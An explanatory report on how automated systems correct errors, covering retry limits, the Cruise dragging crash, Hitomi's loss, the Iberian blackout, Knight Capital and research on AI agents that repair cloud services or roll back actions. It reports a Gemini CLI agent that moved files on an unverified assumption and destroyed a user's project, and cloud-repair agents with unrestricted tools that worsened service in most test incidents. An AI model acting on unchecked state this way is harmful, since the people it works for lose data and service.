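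The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which made the changes mandatory, also requires MCAS to use both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew.

The single-activation rule would not have been enough on its own. It still permits one wrong nose-down command, so the limit on movement has to make that command manageable. A faulty reading that swung above and below the threshold might also count as a new event each time, so Boeing added signal processing to protect MCAS from oscillating false readings.

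Several commenters on the order wanted Boeing to remove MCAS. Others, including families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, had concerns about its basic design and whether it would be available after a failure. The FAA replied that the aircraft could continue flying and land safely without MCAS, so leaving it off was acceptable. If the aircraft had needed MCAS to stay in the air, disabling it after a sensor disagreement would have been dangerous, and Boeing would have needed a backup.

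### Repeated trades in the European Union

The EU also limits repetition in automated trading, even when no individual action has failed. Article 15(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to count how many times they have applied an algorithmic trading strategy. After a number of executions that the firm sets in advance, the trading system "shall be automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

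Counting runs makes sense because a trading program can carry out every order correctly while the strategy as a whole loses money or disrupts the market, and a limit that counted only errors would never stop the program. But a limit on runs can also stop a strategy that is working well.

The regulation doesn't specify the number. In its February guidance, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), wrote that firms can set it according to the risk they are willing to take, the type of trading, and how liquid and volatile the market is. Trading, risk and compliance staff should all be involved. Traders must not be able to override the limit, even with someone else's agreement, unless the limit itself has first been thoroughly reviewed. A firm can leave out this control if its strategies don't run repeatedly or another control does the same job, but it must justify this in its annual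 self-assessment.

This guidance is not binding. It followed a 2024 review in which supervisors found that firms' controls on orders varied widely and were not always robust. Article 15(3) doesn't say what the designated person must check before switching the system back on.

### How to choose the limit

The recloser shows how the odds of success change with each attempt. Suppose the first reclose clears 80 faults out of 100 and three recloses clear 90, roughly in line with the usual estimates. The split between the second and third attempts, and the figure for a fourth, are invented. For each attempt, divide the faults it clears by those that remain afterward. The result is the most harm a failure can do, relative to the benefit of a success, for the attempt to be worth making.

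| Attempt | Faults present before it | Faults it clears | Worthwhile if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80 | 4 times the saving from a success |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 0.54 times |
| Third | 13 | 3 | 0.3 times |
| Fourth | 10 | 1 | 0.11 times |

If a failed retry does a fifth as much harm as a successful one prevents, three retries are worthwhile and a fourth is not. If it does as much harm as a success prevents, the limit should be one retry. If it does more than four times as much, as it may in fire weather, the system should not retry at all. The valve example followed the same pattern.

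The table is based on the assumption that each failure does the same harm, but damage often accumulates. A transformer may survive one surge and fail after several. A second limit is then needed, equal to the total harm the system can tolerate divided by the harm from each attempt. The lower of the two limits should apply. For MCAS, the tolerable total was how far the stabilizer could move before the pilots lost control, so Boeing had to limit the size of each correction as well as the number of activations. For the overloaded service, the total was its spare capacity of 300 requests a second.

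The condition that resets the retry count is as important as the limit on retries. A locked-out recloser and a disabled trading system both need a person to reset them. The redesigned MCAS resets when the angle of attack falls, which is evidence that the original condition has ended. In each case, something outside the correction has to change before the system can start again. The original MCAS lacked this protection, so its count could return to zero while the false reading continued.

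A limit also needs adjusting as evidence accumulates. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS's summary of the EU guidance, advises firms to base their limits on quantitative data, record how often they take effect, and revise them periodically. A limit that never takes effect may be too high to prevent anything. If a limit halts the system every day, it is probably too low, and the staff who re-enable the system may stop looking for the cause.

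## What happens when a system corrects from a wrong picture of its state?

A retry limit contains the damage when a system keeps repeating one action. It protects less when the system responds to a failure with a different action, because that action can do all its harm the first time. In each of the four accidents described here, a system or its operators responded to an unexpected outcome while the recorded state was wrong or incomplete, and the response made things worse.

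### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of them ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why, and released a redacted version of the firm's analysis (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timeline from the same material and was more critical of the car's design.

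The car and a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left set off together when their light turned green. A woman was crossing the road ahead, against the pedestrian signal. The car's software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed in front of it. She left the lane but then stopped in front of the Nissan. The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it used those paths only to check whether either would get in the car's way. It did not consider what would follow if the Nissan hit her.

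The Nissan struck the pedestrian at 21.7 mph and threw her into the automated car's lane. The car's software then tracked her only intermittently. It started braking a quarter of a second before contact because it had detected something in the road, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that braking could have prevented this impact only if it had begun at least 0.78 seconds earlier, when she landed in the lane. Koopman counts this as a missed opportunity, but the car would have had to react with no delay. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

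The car's next action depended less on reaction time than on which part of the car the software identified as the point of impact. The software determined this from tracking data recorded just before contact. The lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) could then detect only one of the woman's legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane, so the software got her position wrong and classified the collision as a side impact. It didn't need to recognise her as a person, because after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

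The software would have ordered an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, so even this response should have left it where it was, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

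The manoeuvre ended after a second unexpected outcome: the woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel's rotation stopped matching the others. The software treated the mismatch as a sign of reduced driving ability and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never identified what was wrong, but a rule that stops a car when it isn't moving as commanded can work without a diagnosis.

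Several checks could have exposed the error earlier. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. A front wheel also ran over her, triggering the anti-lock brakes 0.23 seconds after the impact. The software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, so her disappearance directly in front of the car was a reason to suspect she was underneath it.

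The simplest check was to wait for a person. Koopman (2024) explains in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the car asked remote staff in Arizona for help but moved without waiting for their guidance. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already begun the manoeuvre. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car shouldn't move until it is clear where any pedestrians are, including whether any are under the car.

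The pull-over rule existed because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. San Francisco's emergency services had also complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads. Koopman suggests that these complaints may have influenced the design, but he has no direct evidence that they did.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that would keep a car stationary after a similar crash (Krisher, 2023, *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*). How well this works depends on how the software recognises a similar crash. If it still has to determine which side of the car hit the person, it can make the same mistake again. Keeping the car stationary after any impact with a possible pedestrian would avoid that problem but block lanes more often.

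Cruise's staff had a wrong picture of the crash too. Shortly after midnight, the communications team wrote in a draft statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. According to an interviewer's later notes, one remote operator had seen the car pulling over, but this information had not reached the team. An engineer found evidence in the remote centre's data that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. The full video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. Even after executives knew about the dragging, the company did not correct its account to the media.

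### The Hitomi satellite

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite that launched in February 2016 and broke up on 26 March. Japan's space agency, JAXA, investigated the loss and published its findings that year.

Hitomi had just turned to point at a new target and was supposed to hold still. It determined its orientation using gyroscopes and a star tracker. The gyroscopes measured rotation continuously, but with a small error that changed over time. The star tracker compared the stars in view with a catalogue, which allowed the software to estimate the gyroscope error and subtract it. After the turn, the star tracker supplied data briefly and then stopped. The software had given those few readings a lot of weight, so its estimate of the gyroscope error jumped to a wrong value and stayed there. It therefore calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees per hour when it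 was still.

The control system used its reaction wheels, heavy flywheels that turn a satellite one way by spinning the other way, to counter a rotation that did not exist. This set the satellite rotating in the opposite direction. The recorded state now showed the satellite as steady, so the correction appeared to have worked.

When the star tracker began supplying data again, its readings could have exposed the error, but the software rejected any that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. This rule is useful when a star tracker has matched the wrong stars, but it assumes that the estimate is more reliable than the reading. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the satellite turned one degree in less than three minutes, and after that the software discarded correct readings because they differed too much from its incorrect estimate.

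Hitomi also had sun sensors, which could have shown that it was turning away from the Sun. But the fault-detection software calculated the Sun's direction from the estimated orientation instead of using the sensors, so its check could not reveal that the estimate was wrong.

The wheels can store only a limited amount of spin. Hitomi normally shed the excess by using electromagnets to push against the Earth's magnetic field, but this works only if the software knows which way the satellite is facing. As the spin built up towards the limit, the control system switched to an emergency mode that used thrusters to point the satellite at the Sun. The thruster settings were wrong because staff had changed them weeks earlier, after Hitomi extended a long boom that altered its balance, and had not properly tested the new values in a simulation. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its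 solar panels and the boom broke off.

The break-up therefore required two unrelated errors. The false rotation estimate made the satellite turn slowly, and engineers might have recovered from that. The emergency mode was supposed to bring the satellite to a safe state, but it could not do so with those settings.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

Google's Gemini CLI is an AI agent that works through a computer's command line. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying it out on Windows, asked it to move his project files into a new folder. He later published an account of the session.

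The agent sent a command to create the folder. Gupta could not find the folder anywhere and concluded that the command had failed but the agent had treated it as successful. The agent then began moving files to the folder's address. When no folder exists at the destination, a Windows move command can treat the address as a new file name and rename the file instead of moving it into a folder. In Gupta's reconstruction, the files all received the same name and each replaced the one before it, leaving only the last.

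Gupta worked out this explanation after the files were gone. Windows command shells differ in how they handle such a move, and some refuse to give several files the same name, so the evidence that the folder was missing is stronger than the evidence for exactly how the files were lost. The agent also apologized and called its failure catastrophic, but like the PocketOS agent's confession, the apology is not evidence of what happened inside the model.

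The agent could have listed the new folder before moving anything, which would have taken one harmless command. It could also have used a form of the move command that fails if the destination isn't a folder. The move wasn't urgent, since the files were safe where they were.

Checking preconditions against a model, as PLANEX did, would not have saved Gupta's files, because the agent's record wrongly listed the folder as existing. The agent needed to check the disk to find that the folder was missing.

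### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade website, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts (MW) of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel had 49 members and was led by experts from operators that the blackout did not affect. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

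Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits, along with several other quantities. If the voltage at a power station gets too high, protection equipment disconnects the station to prevent damage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power. Operators can connect large coils called shunt reactors to absorb it, and many power stations can absorb it too.

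Around midday, the operators were dealing with oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between parts of the grid. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, describes two main episodes. One mainly affected Spain and Portugal, and each swing took about 1.6 seconds. The other lasted from 12:19 to 12:22 and extended across continental Europe, and each swing took nearly five seconds.

Control-room staff responded by reducing exports to France, connecting lines within southern Spain, and changing how a direct-current link to France operated. They switched the link from imitating an ordinary line, where the flow adjusts to conditions, to carrying a fixed amount of power (Electric Power Research Institute [EPRI], 2025).

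According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), these measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because they left transmission lines more lightly loaded. The voltage was still within its operating range. However, Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, and the panel found little margin between the Spanish limit and the level at which power stations disconnect. An increase within the permitted range could therefore use up much of the remaining margin before disconnection.

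The oscillations reduced the margin in another way. The voltage had dipped during them, so staff disconnected shunt reactors to raise it, but did not reconnect all the reactors afterwards. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the reactors manually, and when the voltage began to climb they could not connect the rest in time.

The automatic disconnections then began at 12:32:57, when a generator's transformer disconnected and the area around Granada lost 355 MW of generation. This also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the stations that remained. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss at Granada, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco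 had also disconnected.

As generation fell, the grid's frequency fell too, and automatic equipment cut off customers to bring supply and demand back into balance. This is the standard correction for low frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that cutting off customers can sometimes make high voltage worse. The panel found that the disconnections could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

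| Action | Taken by | Problem it addressed | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting exports, connecting lines, fixing the flow on the link to France | Control-room staff | Oscillations | Raised it |
| Disconnecting shunt reactors | Control-room staff | Low voltage during the oscillations | Raised it |
| Disconnecting power stations | Automatic protection | High voltage at the stations | Raised it elsewhere |
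| Cutting off customers | Automatic load shedding | Falling frequency | May have raised it |

The operators had accurate measurements of the oscillations but a wrong picture of how power stations would behave as the voltage rose. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) explains that the company, which operates Spain's transmission grid, had planned the day assuming that every generator would meet its legal obligations. The report blames generators that disconnected incorrectly or did not help to control voltage as required.

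The expert panel's findings partly support this. Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much reactive power as they should have, and many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. But many renewable generators were operating in a mode that could not respond to voltage, and EPRI notes that Spanish regulations prescribed that mode. So part of the missing voltage control resulted from the rules, and Red Eléctrica could have known about that part without measuring anything.

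Comparing each power station's actual reactive output with its target could have shown the rest of the gap. The panel made this comparison afterwards, and also found that generators faced no financial consequence for missing the target. If control room staff had made the comparison on the morning of the blackout, they would have had better reason to reconnect the reactors early, or to doubt that the grid could safely take a further rise in voltage.

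EPRI also criticises the corrections. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage control, and notes that decision-support software typically runs every five or ten minutes, so it can fall behind when operators switch equipment quickly. EPRI concludes that the measures did not remove the cause of the oscillations, because the oscillations kept returning. This is compatible with the panel's finding that the measures damped each oscillation. EPRI also asks why operators did not start hydroelectric plants, which many grids use to damp oscillations.

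Red Eléctrica's account and EPRI's review both need some caution. Red Eléctrica was defending its own decisions. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, paid for EPRI's review, which relied on the panel's earlier factual report. The panel included a Red Eléctrica representative, but also many members with no stake in the outcome, and it found no single root cause. The panel's evidence supports the claim that the measures against oscillations narrowed the voltage margin, but it doesn't show that the grid would have survived without them, because leaving a large oscillation alone is also dangerous.

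### What the four cases have in common

| Case | What was wrong | Correction that followed | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | A diagnosis: the software took a frontal impact for a side impact | Pulling over | The side camera, or waiting for remote staff |
| Hitomi | A measurement: the software calculated a rotation that did not exist | Spinning the wheels, then firing thrusters | The star tracker or the sun sensors |
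| Gemini CLI | An unchecked command: the folder did not exist | Moving files to its address | Listing the folder |
| Iberian grid | An assumption: power stations would help to hold the voltage down | Damping the oscillations | Comparing the stations' reactive output with their targets |

Checking that the last command worked would have saved Gupta's files, but it would not have helped the Iberian operators, because their measures did damp the oscillations. They needed to check what those measures had done to the voltage. When a correction can affect several quantities that have limits, checking only the one that prompted it can make a harmful correction look successful.

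Hitomi's software monitored the result of its correction using the same faulty estimate that had prompted the correction. A useful check needs evidence that the original error has not affected. The original MCAS had a similar weakness because it relied on a single sensor. More data from the same lidar tracking would probably have added little for the Cruise car, but the side camera showed the woman's legs.

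The time available for a check varied widely. The Cruise software moved the car again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, although remote staff were about to connect. The work on Gupta's files could have been delayed indefinitely. On the Iberian grid, about ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the start of the rapid voltage rise, so staff had some time to reassess before the automatic disconnections began. Once those began, no person could have assessed each step.

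Hindsight makes the right check in each accident look more obvious than it was. Sensors disagree often, usually for harmless reasons. A robotaxi that stopped for every brief, unclassified detection would stop too often to be useful, and a satellite that trusted every star reading would sometimes turn to face the wrong way. These cases show which evidence could have exposed an error, but not how often the same evidence would raise a false alarm.

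These cases also don't give a rate of harm, because they were chosen for corrections that went wrong. The comparison leaves out every pull-over that prevented a second crash and every oscillation that operators damped without trouble. Krisher reports Cruise's estimate that, without the new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when this crash happened. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such crash in five million miles was between about 5% and 39%. One crash is compatible with that range but does little to confirm it. A reliable rate would require a record of every time a car pulled over after a collision, including the times it did so safely.

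## Is undoing the failed action safer than trying something new?

Rollback is attractive because it returns the system to a state that people have already seen working, while a new corrective action leads to one nobody has assessed. For example, if a new version of a website crashes, engineers can restore the previous version without knowing what went wrong.

Undoing a failed action works only if the earlier state is still reachable and still safe. Some effects can't be undone, such as an email that a customer has already read. Other people may also have acted on the change. If a shop lowers a price by mistake and a hundred customers place orders, restoring the price doesn't cancel the orders. Other parts of the system may have changed too. If the new version of a website has converted the database to a new format, the previous version may be unable to read it. In these cases, a rollback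 has effects of its own and needs a risk assessment like any other action.

### Four classes of action

Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, classifies actions by how a system can recover if they fail. The paper describes a system for repairing cloud software made up of many small services. AI agents propose repairs, and a small trusted program checks each one before carrying it out.

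| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | The system can repeat the action if it fails | Restarting a service |
| Reversible | A fixed opposite action exists, and the system can apply it automatically | Adding three copies of a service, then removing three |
| Compensatable | The plan must include a specific step to make up for the action | Diverting traffic away from a service, then sending it back |
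| Irreversible | Nothing can undo the action | Deleting a database table |

The trusted program blocks irreversible actions unless a person authorises them separately. It treats payments and messages to users as irreversible.

An action's reversibility class doesn't measure its safety. Bindschaedler points out that a reversible action can still do harm before the system reverses it. Restarting a service can also disrupt the services that depend on it. In data from Alibaba, a restart affected a median of 8 services and a maximum of 177. Even restoring an old configuration counts only as compensatable, so the plan has to include a way to repair any damage if the restoration goes wrong.

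Bindschaedler tested the system by injecting faults into a small social-network application. Agents with unrestricted tools made the service markedly worse in 27 of 30 incidents. When agents could use only seven permitted actions and another agent reviewed each plan, none of 50 incidents became markedly worse, though with a sample that size the true rate could be as high as 7%. The improvement came mostly from preventing dangerous actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well undoing them works.

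### Compensating transactions

Since the 1980s, engineers have had a method for handling actions that a later action can compensate for. In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A long transaction can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed dividing it into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions run to make up for the ones that completed.

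For example, a travel agent's software books a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If the car booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. The cancellations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

The traveller again has no bookings but may have paid a cancellation fee. The airline may also have turned away another customer while the traveller held the last seat, and cancelling won't bring that customer back. This can happen because each step of a saga takes effect before anyone knows whether the whole sequence will succeed. Compensation therefore aims for an acceptable state, which may differ from the original one.

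Designers can reduce the problem by leaving until last the steps that are hardest to compensate for. The software should email the traveller only after all three bookings have succeeded. Designers also need a plan for when a compensation fails. Bindschaedler's system records the failure and alerts a person, because trying to compensate for a failed compensation could go on indefinitely.

### Knight Capital

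On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. An attempt to undo the latest change made the fault worse. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

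The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop on its own. This did no harm while the function stayed switched off.

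In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could use a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders.

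Staff looked for the cause while the program was still trading. One fix they tried was removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The old software had been harmless for years only because no order switched Power Peg on. Restoring it was dangerous once orders were arriving with the flag that activated Power Peg. To roll back completely, Knight would also have had to stop those orders or mark them differently.

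In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Rolling back the software could not reverse those trades, so Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, which it closed at a loss. The order doesn't separate the losses that followed the rollback from the rest, so the rollback's share of the $460 million is unknown.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". These might have warned them, but staff did not generally read such messages and did not use them to diagnose the problem. Knight also had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally. Disconnecting it from the market would have stopped the unwanted trades even if nobody knew the cause.

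### Undoing a repair and trying again

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that repairs cloud services and can undo its repairs. Separate language-model agents detect a failure, diagnose it and attempt a repair. The system then checks whether the alerts have cleared, the service is healthy and its normal work is running. If the repair has failed, an undo agent reverses it before the next attempt.

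Undoing each failed attempt lets the next one start from the same state. Otherwise, a second repair might fail because of changes the first one made, and the agents would have trouble telling the original fault from the damage they had added.

Chen and colleagues call their safety condition transactional no-regression. A transaction is a group of repair commands, and the condition requires that each group leaves the system no worse than it was before. To meet it, the system needs:

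- an undo for every command that restores the actual state as well as the record of it;
- control over who else can make changes, because an undo could otherwise erase another engineer's work;
- a measure of health that covers everything the repair might damage (on the Iberian grid, voltage as well as oscillations).

The condition applies only at the end of a transaction. Customers can still suffer between a bad command and its undo, so each group of commands has to be small.

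The undo requirement is the hardest to meet outside a cloud operator's own systems. Bindschaedler notes that this kind of undo needs snapshots (saved copies of the earlier state). An operator can save a service's configuration before changing it but can't take a snapshot of a customer's bank account.

Chen and colleagues report that their system's success rate is at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of simulated cloud failures. They also report that the no-regression condition improves repairs. But the 1.5 figure comes from comparing whole systems, so undoing may account for only part of the improvement.

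Most evidence about rolling back agents' actions comes from code repositories and test set-ups, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research. One account from a working network is *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) by Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network. It describes agents that may take only reversible actions. They save each device's configuration before changing it and restore it automatically if a later check fails. Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, and that every rollback finished within its time limit. These are the operator's own results, and the paper doesn't give the number of rollbacks.

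### Checking whether there is anything to undo

A system also has to know whether an action took effect before it can decide whether to undo or repeat it. *UndoBench* gives agents simulated business tasks and interrupts the runs at different points. Each interrupted run has a matching run without the fault, which lets the researchers limit their measure of recovery to tasks the agent could otherwise do. One experiment used four tasks and two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

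| Response to the fault | Fault before the action: tasks recovered | Fault partway through: tasks recovered | Reply lost afterwards: tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key that lets the service block duplicates | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If an action fails before taking effect, there is nothing to undo, so a plain retry works as well as anything else. When the reply is lost, checking whether the action took effect before acting again makes a large difference. However, the researchers added the checking method after the main study, and four tasks are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere.

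The key made little difference because many of the simulated services ignored it. When the researchers made every service block duplicates, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97% across all twelve test tasks.

Faults partway through an action were the hardest to handle. Checking first worked in every run of one task, a software release, because the agent could see that the new version was already in place and only had to direct users to it. Checking first failed in every run of the other three tasks. In one, an interrupted command left behind a lock file that blocked later commands. In another, the lookup did not show a partial upload, so the agent sent the file again.

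A rollback might have helped with these half-finished changes, but UndoBench did not test rollback or sagas. Agents can't take snapshots of remote cloud or payment services, so there was no saved copy to restore, and nobody had defined the compensating actions that sagas need. UndoBench classified only one of its twelve tasks as reversible, nine as compensatable and two as irreversible. An agent that works through other companies' services probably faces similar limits.

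Sometimes an agent can neither undo an action nor check it. In a test of lost replies on twelve tasks, seven of the tasks gave the agent no way to see whether its action had worked. The checking method did not repeat the action on those seven and scored 100% on all of them. This worked because the action had always taken effect in that test. If the request had never reached the service, doing nothing would have left the task unfinished.

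### Returning an agent to an earlier step

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, so a mistake can leave a menu open or overwrite a file. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent does better resuming from an earlier step or starting again.

Researchers took tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed and used a language model to find the step where each attempt first went wrong. They then returned the computer to an earlier state and let the agent continue. The agent succeeded more often when it resumed partway through than when it started over, even when the researchers chose the earlier step at random. This advantage shrank as the agent got more attempts.

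The researchers restored those states exactly. In a separate experiment, agents had to return to an earlier state using the mouse and keyboard. Unless told to do this, they rarely tried, and EvoCUA-32B succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Explicit instructions raised the average success rate across the models by about 18 percentage points, but no agent succeeded reliably.

Bang and colleagues tested whether an agent could return to an earlier point in a task, using sequences of actions that had completed the task every time the researchers replayed them. When the agent claimed to be back, they replayed the remaining actions from there. The recovery counted as successful only if the screen matched the earlier one and the replay completed the original task. A matching screen was not enough because a hidden settings file could have changed without altering it. Engineers could apply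 a similar test to other rollbacks by checking that something that worked in the earlier state works again.

Adding a recovery step had mixed results on full tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure comes from only two runs, and the differences are about the same size as the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance.

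In one failed recovery, an agent was supposed to return to a point where a font menu was open, but a terminal window was covering the screen. The agent assumed the recovery had worked and tried to scroll through the menu. Trying to undo one mistake had created a new difference between the recorded state and the actual one.

### Using reversibility to decide when to ask a person

If an action is easy to undo, a system may be able to take it with less supervision. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, turn this idea into a score. Their system, GuardedAct, asks a language model for possible repairs to a cloud application and simulates each one on a simplified copy. It then calculates

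R = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the repair's blast radius, the disruption the simulation predicts across the affected services. Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. The reversibility value r runs from 0 for an irreversible action to 1 for an easily reversed one. If R is at least 0.6, GuardedAct carries out the repair automatically. Otherwise it refers the decision to a person.

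In an invented case, the model proposes restarting a payment service, and the simulation predicts problems in three services. Each service's traffic weight is multiplied by the share of the simulated minute in which it runs badly, and B is the sum of the results.

| Service | Traffic weight | Time running badly | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 1.0 | 30 of 60 seconds | 0.5 |
| Refunds | 0.5 | 24 of 60 seconds | 0.2 |
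| Receipts | 0.2 | 30 of 60 seconds | 0.1 |

The restart's blast radius, B, is therefore 0.8. If the most disruptive repair on the list has a blast radius, Bmax, of 1.6, then B ÷ Bmax is 0.5. GuardedAct gives restarts an r of 0.10, so R = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and a person must review the restart.

Cai and colleagues set the reversibility values using 30 hand-labelled recovery traces (records of past repairs), an average of six for each of the five types of action. Small errors in these values can change the decision. If r for a restart were 0.20, R would be exactly 0.6 and the same restart would run without review.

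The values also determine how disruptive each type of action can be before GuardedAct asks a person:

| Action | r | Runs automatically if its blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax |
| Diverting traffic away before a restart (drain) | 0.20 | 50% |
| Shifting traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% |
| Limiting the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size |

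GuardedAct always runs a configuration rollback automatically, however much disruption the simulation predicts, because a rollback can never score below 0.90. Removing the new code at Knight Capital was a similar action, and a system using a score like this would probably have allowed it.

Another weakness is that each repair's score depends on the other repairs on the list. If the model in the example also proposed a repair with a blast radius of 3.2, the restart's score would rise from 0.55 to 0.775. GuardedAct would then run the restart automatically, even though it would be no safer. A fixed value for Bmax would avoid this.

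Unlike the review rule for the valve, the formula has no term for the chance that the recorded state is wrong, so repeated failed repairs don't make a review more likely. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct can automatically run a repair that looks safe in the simulation but targets the wrong service.

In 500 trials with five kinds of fault in one test application, GuardedAct restored the system 87.4% of the time, compared with 64% for a language model that carried out its own repairs directly. GuardedAct degraded 5.2% of previously unaffected services, compared with 25.6% for the language model, and sent 35% of actions to a person. When a repair failed and the system tried to reverse it, the language model succeeded 55% of the time and GuardedAct 90%, so one in ten of GuardedAct's rollbacks failed even after a simulation had checked that they were feasible.

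## When is stopping more dangerous than continuing?

GuardedAct sent about a third of its actions to a person, and a cloud service can often keep running at reduced performance while that person decides. But stopping to ask after every unexpected outcome is safe only if the system can reach a safe state and someone can answer before the danger grows. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a spacecraft near Jupiter cannot get an answer from Earth within an hour. A car can stop almost anywhere, but some of those places are unsafe.

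### Waymo's backlog in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog that caused some cars to add to the congestion.

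Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

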